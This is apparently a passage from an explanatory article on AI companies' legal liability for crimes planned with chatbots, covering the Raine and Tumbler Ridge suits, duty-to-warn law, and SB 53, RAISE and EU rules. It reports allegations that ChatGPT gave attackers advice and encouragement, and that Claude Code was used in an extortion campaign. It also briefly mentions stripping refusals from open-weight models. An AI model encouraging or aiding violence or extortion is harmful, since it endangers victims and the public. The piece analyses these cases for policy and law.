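OpenAI used this defence in November 2025, when it answered a suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. It invoked Section 230, denied causing his death, and argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms. The misuse argument may be stronger in a suit by a murder victim's family, because the murderer chose to harm somebody else. But the victim never agreed to OpenAI's terms, and courts can still hold a company liable for misuse it should have foreseen.

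### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who are suing OpenAI in the United States, allege that ChatGPT made the attack easier by giving advice and encouragement, and that OpenAI knew about the danger and didn't tell the police. The second claim doesn't depend on whether a chatbot's answers are speech, because it concerns a decision that people made.

American law doesn't usually require anyone to protect a stranger from somebody else's crime. An exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychologist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. Nobody warned her or her family, and he killed her. California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten.

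OpenAI isn't a therapist, and many courts apply the exception only when the patient has threatened an identifiable person. But users may confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, and here, if the complaint is accurate, OpenAI's own threat specialists had recommended calling the police. Requiring a company to report a user once trained staff have concluded that the user is dangerous would be a modest step, much smaller than requiring it to search every conversation for threats. That reporting duty would cover Tumbler Ridge but probably not Florida State, where nobody seems to have noticed the suspect's messages in time.

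The plaintiffs also allege a motive for OpenAI's silence. According to ABC News, they say that reporting to the police would have meant handing over chats in which ChatGPT coached a teenager, exposing OpenAI to "catastrophic liability". The allegation is unproved, but companies do have this incentive. The more a company has to pay for what its model said, the more reason it has to withhold the evidence, unless staying silent would cost it even more.

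In OpenAI's public reply, a spokesperson called the killings an "unspeakable tragedy" and said the company was committed to working with governments and the police, but didn't address the legal claims. A federal judge in San Francisco allowed the plaintiffs to file the details of the chats publicly, but no court has decided whether OpenAI is liable.

The law on child sexual abuse images is a partial model for a reporting duty. American online services must report the images they find but don't have to search for them, and they have broad protection from lawsuits over the reports. A similar rule for threats would give companies less reason to stay silent. However, an abuse image is illegal in itself, whereas a violent message may come from a novelist or from someone frightened of their own thoughts.

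Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts, so many innocent people would lose some privacy under a duty to warn. If victims could sue companies only for failing to report threats, companies would probably pass too many of those alerts to the police. Some troubled users might then switch to a model that runs on their own computer and reports nothing.

### Laws written for catastrophes

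Lawmakers have begun to regulate the most capable AI models directly, but mainly to prevent disasters:

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic harm from the most powerful models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California's |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation |

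SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law, such as expert help with a biological weapon, or a serious crime that an AI system commits without meaningful human oversight.

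The crimes described so far fall well short of that. The Tumbler Ridge killer shot 35 other people, counting the dead and the wounded, and her guns aren't on the list. The criminal who used Claude Code against 17 organisations demanded no more than half a million dollars from most of them, and directed the agent personally.

California's definition also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. This exclusion is close to marginal risk, and it would cover most of what ChatGPT told Ikner about guns. But it could leave out Bostrom's attention hazard, since the method an assistant picks out may already be public.

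The EU's AI Act goes somewhat further, requiring the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, which can include a single death. The European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties since August 2026. But the reports go to regulators, who can fine a company without compensating anyone. The California and New York laws don't give crime victims a new right to sue either.

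Ordinary crime therefore falls mostly under the older law of negligence, defective products, and aiding and abetting, which works only if there is someone to sue. Florida argues that ChatGPT was already defective when it left OpenAI's control. If someone downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals, the developer can argue that the defect came later, and the person who altered the model may be anonymous or have no money. Victims of a crime planned with a truly unrestricted assistant could therefore have the least chance of compensation.
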